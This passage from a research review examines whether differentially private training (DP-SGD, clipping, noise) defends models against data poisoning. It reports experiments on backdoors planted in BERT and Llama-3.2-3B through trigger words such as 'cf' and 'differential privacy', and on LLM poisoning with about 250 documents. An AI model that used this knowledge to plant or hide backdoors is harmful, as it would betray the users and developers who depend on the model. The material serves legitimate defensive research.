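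Their results also suggest that vulnerability to poisoning depends on settings left out of the standard privacy analysis. On the clothing images with a proven ε of 4, the measured limit was between 0.71 and 0.89 when every run started from the same initial weights, and between 0.02 and 0.18 when the initial weights varied widely. Training accuracy was 96% to 98% throughout. The difference may mean that random initial weights protect the model, or only that they hide the effect of this attack.

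In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) extended auditing to other learners, including random forests. They poisoned a single item and looked at many features of the trained model instead of one number. For logistic regression, they used a form of the 2019 attack as a comparison and noted that its hand-derived gradients do not carry over easily to other models.

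How closely an audit can match the proven ε depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and change. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) surveyed audits in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*. They found accurate audits for simple algorithms, and for DP-SGD when the auditor has unusual powers, such as inserting gradients directly. Audits of DP-SGD were still loose when the auditor could only add a training item and inspect the final model, except for simple logistic regression. Audits that need just one training run were also loose, and the best had shown an ε of about 4.5 when the proven value was 8.

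*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable than the survey. It reports audits that come within 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings, including some where the auditor sees only the final model. The survey uses a stricter standard, calling an audit tight only if it matches the true value. Modi and colleagues also warn that many of the best results rely on statistical shortcuts that can inflate the measured ε. One-run audits have improved as well. The method in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) gives higher limits than earlier one-run methods and detects faulty implementations of DP-SGD that they miss. This matters for poisoning because the lower bound on the attack cost depends on ε, and a programming error can make the real ε much larger than the stated one.

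Modi and colleagues also tested a defence against the audits. During training, their method repeatedly drops the items with the most extreme gradients in each class, up to about 10% of the data in total, and they prove that this does not weaken the privacy guarantee. At a proven ε of 10, ClipBKD gave lower bounds on ε of 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and 3.46 on a set of handwritten digits. With the filter, both bounds fell to zero, and test accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. The filter evidently removes this kind of poison, but the proven ε is still 10, so the guarantee is no stronger than before against an attacker whose items look ordinary.

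## Whether private training protects better than ordinary training

Ma and colleagues' theorem covers only private models. Anyone choosing a defence also needs to know how private and ordinary learners compare when both train on the poisoned data. A learner that ignores its data and picks a model at random has ε = 0 and is immune to poisoning, but it is useless. Real private learners have a milder form of the same problem, since their noise causes some of the errors that an attacker would otherwise have to cause.

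### Logistic regression with and without privacy

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, made the missing comparison between private and ordinary training. Their attacker tries to make the model misclassify one test item by replacing five training items with copies of it under the wrong label. The learner is logistic regression with objective perturbation, which approaches ordinary training as ε grows, so they could attribute any difference to privacy. They used a version of the 2019 synthetic data with every point moved onto a circle, and the 3s and 5s from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They attacked 100 test items one at a time (an appendix says 20) and averaged the results over 100 training runs.

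Their measure of vulnerability uses the loss L on the attacked item:

V = (L[private, poisoned] − L[ordinary, clean]) / (L[ordinary, poisoned] − L[ordinary, clean]).

A perfect defence has V = 0, meaning the defended model does as well on poisoned data as an ordinary model does on clean data. Using no defence gives V = 1, and a defence with V above 1 is worse than none. Ma, Zhu and Hsu also measured "friendly fire", the probability that privacy alone raises the loss on an item by more than 0.1 when nobody has poisoned the data.

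| Data | ε | Accuracy of private model | Median V | Median friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 | 0.19 |

The ordinary models' accuracy rounded to 100%. Private training did worse than no defence at every setting, and stronger privacy made it worse.

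The numerator of V combines two harms, the loss that privacy adds on clean data and the loss that poison then adds to the private model, so we cannot conclude from these numbers that poison harms a private model more than an ordinary one. Suppose poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss from 0.05 to 0.07 and a private model's loss from 0.50 to 0.51. The private model's loss rises half as much, yet V is 23. Something like this probably happened on MNIST, where five poisoned images among more than 11,000 hardly affect an ordinary model, so the denominator is small. That would explain why V is so much higher there than on the synthetic data, even though the private models are about equally accurate.

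Whether an error comes from poisoning or from privacy noise may not matter to someone who relies on the prediction. If a model misclassifies an item, Oprea and Jagielski write, "it doesn't matter whether it was due to poisoning or privacy". But the distinction does affect how far their result carries over to other attacks, because a stronger attack raises the denominator and the harm from noise then counts for less.

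They also found that the items easiest to poison tended to be the ones that private models most often misclassified. For each of 100 items, they measured how much a single poisoned copy raised an ordinary model's loss and how many of 250 private models classified the item correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST (with the poisoning measure on a log scale). This is probably because poisoning and the noise added for privacy both shift the boundary between the classes, and items close to it are the first to change sides. If a defender uses private training to protect these items, the noise may therefore cause the model to misclassify them anyway.

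Oprea and Jagielski say that none of this contradicts the 2019 paper, because its theorem does not cover ordinary models. They consider the theorem more useful when a learner has to be private anyway, for example because of regulation, and the question is how well the learner will withstand poisoning.

### Clipping as an explanation

Other researchers had found that DP-SGD does resist some attacks. Oprea and Jagielski suggest that this protection may come from gradient clipping rather than the privacy guarantee. Objective perturbation does not clip gradients, which would explain its poor results.

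To test this, Ma, Zhu and Hsu trained the MNIST classifier by gradient steps with clipping but no noise, which gives no differential privacy. With clipping lengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the median V was 5.67, 1.95, 0.24 and 0.94. Accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.7% and 95.3% at the two looser settings, and to 88.0% at the tightest. Clipping can thus give some protection with little loss of accuracy. The evidence is thin, however, because clipping beat ordinary training for only 12 of the 20 targets at the best setting and 10 at the next. They also did not compare these results with training that added noise to the clipped gradients, so the experiment cannot show that noise contributes nothing.

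Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had earlier varied the two parts separately in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They observed that gradients from poisoned items tend to be longer than those from clean items and to point in different directions. They used DP-SGD and a close variant to reduce both differences, without calculating ε or trying to keep it small.

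Clipping alone reduced the damage from their weaker attacks. When they added randomly mislabelled images of dresses and coats, equal to 40% of the clean data, an ordinary classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy and one trained with clipping lost 1.1%. Adding noise to the clipped training gave no further improvement. An attacker using one carefully made record against a classifier of shopping records succeeded 47% of the time, and tight clipping reduced this to 9%.

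Clipping did less well when the attacker could add several records. It raised the average number of records needed from about one to five, but the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time. This is expected, since clipping does not stop the gradients of several poisoned records from adding up. Adding noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy by three quarters. Clipping gave no protection against one attack, which used three images copied thousands of times. That attack lowered the dress-and-coat classifier's accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and by 21.7% with tight clipping.

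Experiments on text give noise a larger role. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model from Google, by poisoning less than 0.5% of the training texts. The trigger was the phrase "differential privacy". They then trained with clipping alone, noise alone, and both, and measured how often the trigger worked:

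| Task | Clipping alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.1% | 90.8% | 33.9% |
| Encyclopedia topics | 99.4% | 99.2% | 44.5% |
| Types of question | 95.1% | 80.2% | 30.8% |

On the encyclopedia task, neither clipping nor noise did anything by itself, but together they more than halved the attack's success, so clipping cannot be the whole explanation. However, the noise in these runs was much too small to give a useful ε, so they are evidence that noise helps as a training technique, not that the privacy guarantee does. Oprea and Jagielski also mention federated learning experiments by Sun and colleagues in which adding noise protected better than clipping alone.

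*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) reports a result on ordinary labelling errors that suggests how clipping works. It studies a training method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss. The training clipped mislabelled items much more often than clean ones, and it made models more accurate until half the labels were wrong, when both kinds of item behaved alike. Random errors are easier to resist than attacks such as ClipBKD, which designs items to avoid clipping.

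### Backdoors in image classifiers

In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) tested several private methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their attacker put a small patch on half the images of one class, 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, and relabelled them as another class. An ordinary model was 91.2% accurate, and the trigger worked 98.1% of the time.

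DP-SGD reduced both numbers, by amounts that depended heavily on the optimizer, the learning rate and the clipping length. In one configuration with heavy noise, tight clipping and a small learning rate, the backdoor remained unusually effective. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model could barely learn what normal images look like but still learned the repeated, conspicuous patch.

DP-SGD did much better against a smaller attack. With patches on a tenth of the class, or 500 images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the trigger's success rate at or below 1%. Its accuracy was 88.7%, about 2.6 percentage points lower than an ordinary model's would have been. The pure-privacy bound cannot explain this protection, because for 500 items at ε = 2 it guarantees only that the cost is at least e^(−1,000) times the clean cost.

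Razmi and colleagues' strongest defence was a non-private version of PATE, a method that trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data, then trains a "student" model on labels chosen by a noisy vote of the teachers. This version removed the noise and used a threshold to discard items on which the teachers disagreed. Splitting the data limits the number of teachers that poisoned data can affect, as in Deep Partition Aggregation. When they added enough noise to make PATE private, its accuracy fell sharply.

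### A backdoor in a language model

An experiment from September 2026 tried DP-SGD on a much larger model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model from Meta with three billion parameters, to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. They had 67,349 training records. To poison a record, they inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place and gave the record the attacker's label. They repeated each setting five times and measured how often the trigger worked:

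| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | over 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

An ordinary model trained on clean data was 95.8% accurate. The private models were between 93.8% and 94.4% accurate at ε = 8, and between 88.1% and 90.3% accurate at ε = 1.

With 67 poisoned records, private training clearly resists this attack better than ordinary training, so the negative result for logistic regression does not hold everywhere. The attack is also far more damaging here. It takes over an ordinary model almost completely, and the few points of accuracy lost to private training are small by comparison. With 3,367 poisoned records, private training still lowers accuracy but adds no protection.

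The researchers say that this pattern follows the 2019 bound, which also gives less protection as the number of poisoned records grows. The results match the bound in direction but not in size. If the attack cost is the share of triggered sentences that the model does not assign to the attacker's class, it can be at most 1. At ε = 1, the lower bound on this cost under pure differential privacy is then at most e^(−67), or about 10⁻²⁹, for 67 poisoned records, so the theorem allows the trigger to work practically every time. Even for six records, the lower bound is at most 0.25%, which would allow a success rate of 99.75%. DP-SGD's nonzero δ weakens the guarantee further.

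Even with more exact accounting, the privacy guarantee does not explain the measured protection. If δ is 10⁻⁵ and DP-SGD behaves like the simple Gaussian mechanism used earlier to estimate certificates, about 17 poisoned records are enough for the guarantee to allow a success rate of 99%. The protection measured at 67 records must therefore come from something the guarantee does not capture, such as how DP-SGD responds to this particular attack.

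The trigger succeeded at similar rates at ε = 1 and ε = 8, which suggests that clipping provides most of the protection. Both settings clip gradients, but ε = 1 requires more noise, which should have made a large difference to the trigger's success if noise were the main protection. With 673 records, the difference between the two rates is smaller than their standard errors would lead one to expect from chance alone. The 2020 audits by Jagielski and colleagues fit this explanation, since a standard backdoor did poorly against clipped training even without noise.

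But the experiment cannot separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, because it includes no run with clipping alone. Both private settings add noise, and the smaller amount may be enough to disrupt the backdoor. Private training may also learn rare patterns more slowly for other reasons. Nor can the experiment separate the number of poisoned records from their share of the data, because the training set always had the same size and the two rose together. The theorem depends on the number, but the effect of clipping might depend more on the share, since each poisoned gradient is combined with the clean ones in its batch.

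The difference matters for models trained on text from the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. At ε = 1, the theorem protects against far fewer than 250 poisoned items. But 250 documents are a tiny share of a large training set, so a defence whose strength depends on the share of poisoned data might still work.

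The same researchers also tried ONION, a filter that removes out-of-place words from the training data and from the model's inputs. It kept the trigger's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every level of poisoning, including 3,367 records, and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Such a filter can easily catch a nonsense word, but a trigger made of natural phrases would be harder to remove. The main advantage of DP-SGD over filters of this kind is that it requires no knowledge of the trigger.

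### The cost in accuracy

The amount of accuracy lost to private training varies widely between tasks. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the attacker subtly changes images without altering their labels, so the poisoned images look much like clean ones and filters do little better than guessing. Private training on CIFAR-10 could reduce the attack's success rate to below 15% only with a loss of more than 20% of validation accuracy.

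The performance loss in the film-review experiment was smaller, perhaps because fine-tuning had little to add to what Llama-3.2-3B could already do. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that works through tampered model code instead of poisoned data. The 2019 theorem does not cover this attack, but DP-SGD at ε = 4 stopped it completely. When fine-tuning was meant to teach the model something new, the defence also removed more than half of the improvement.
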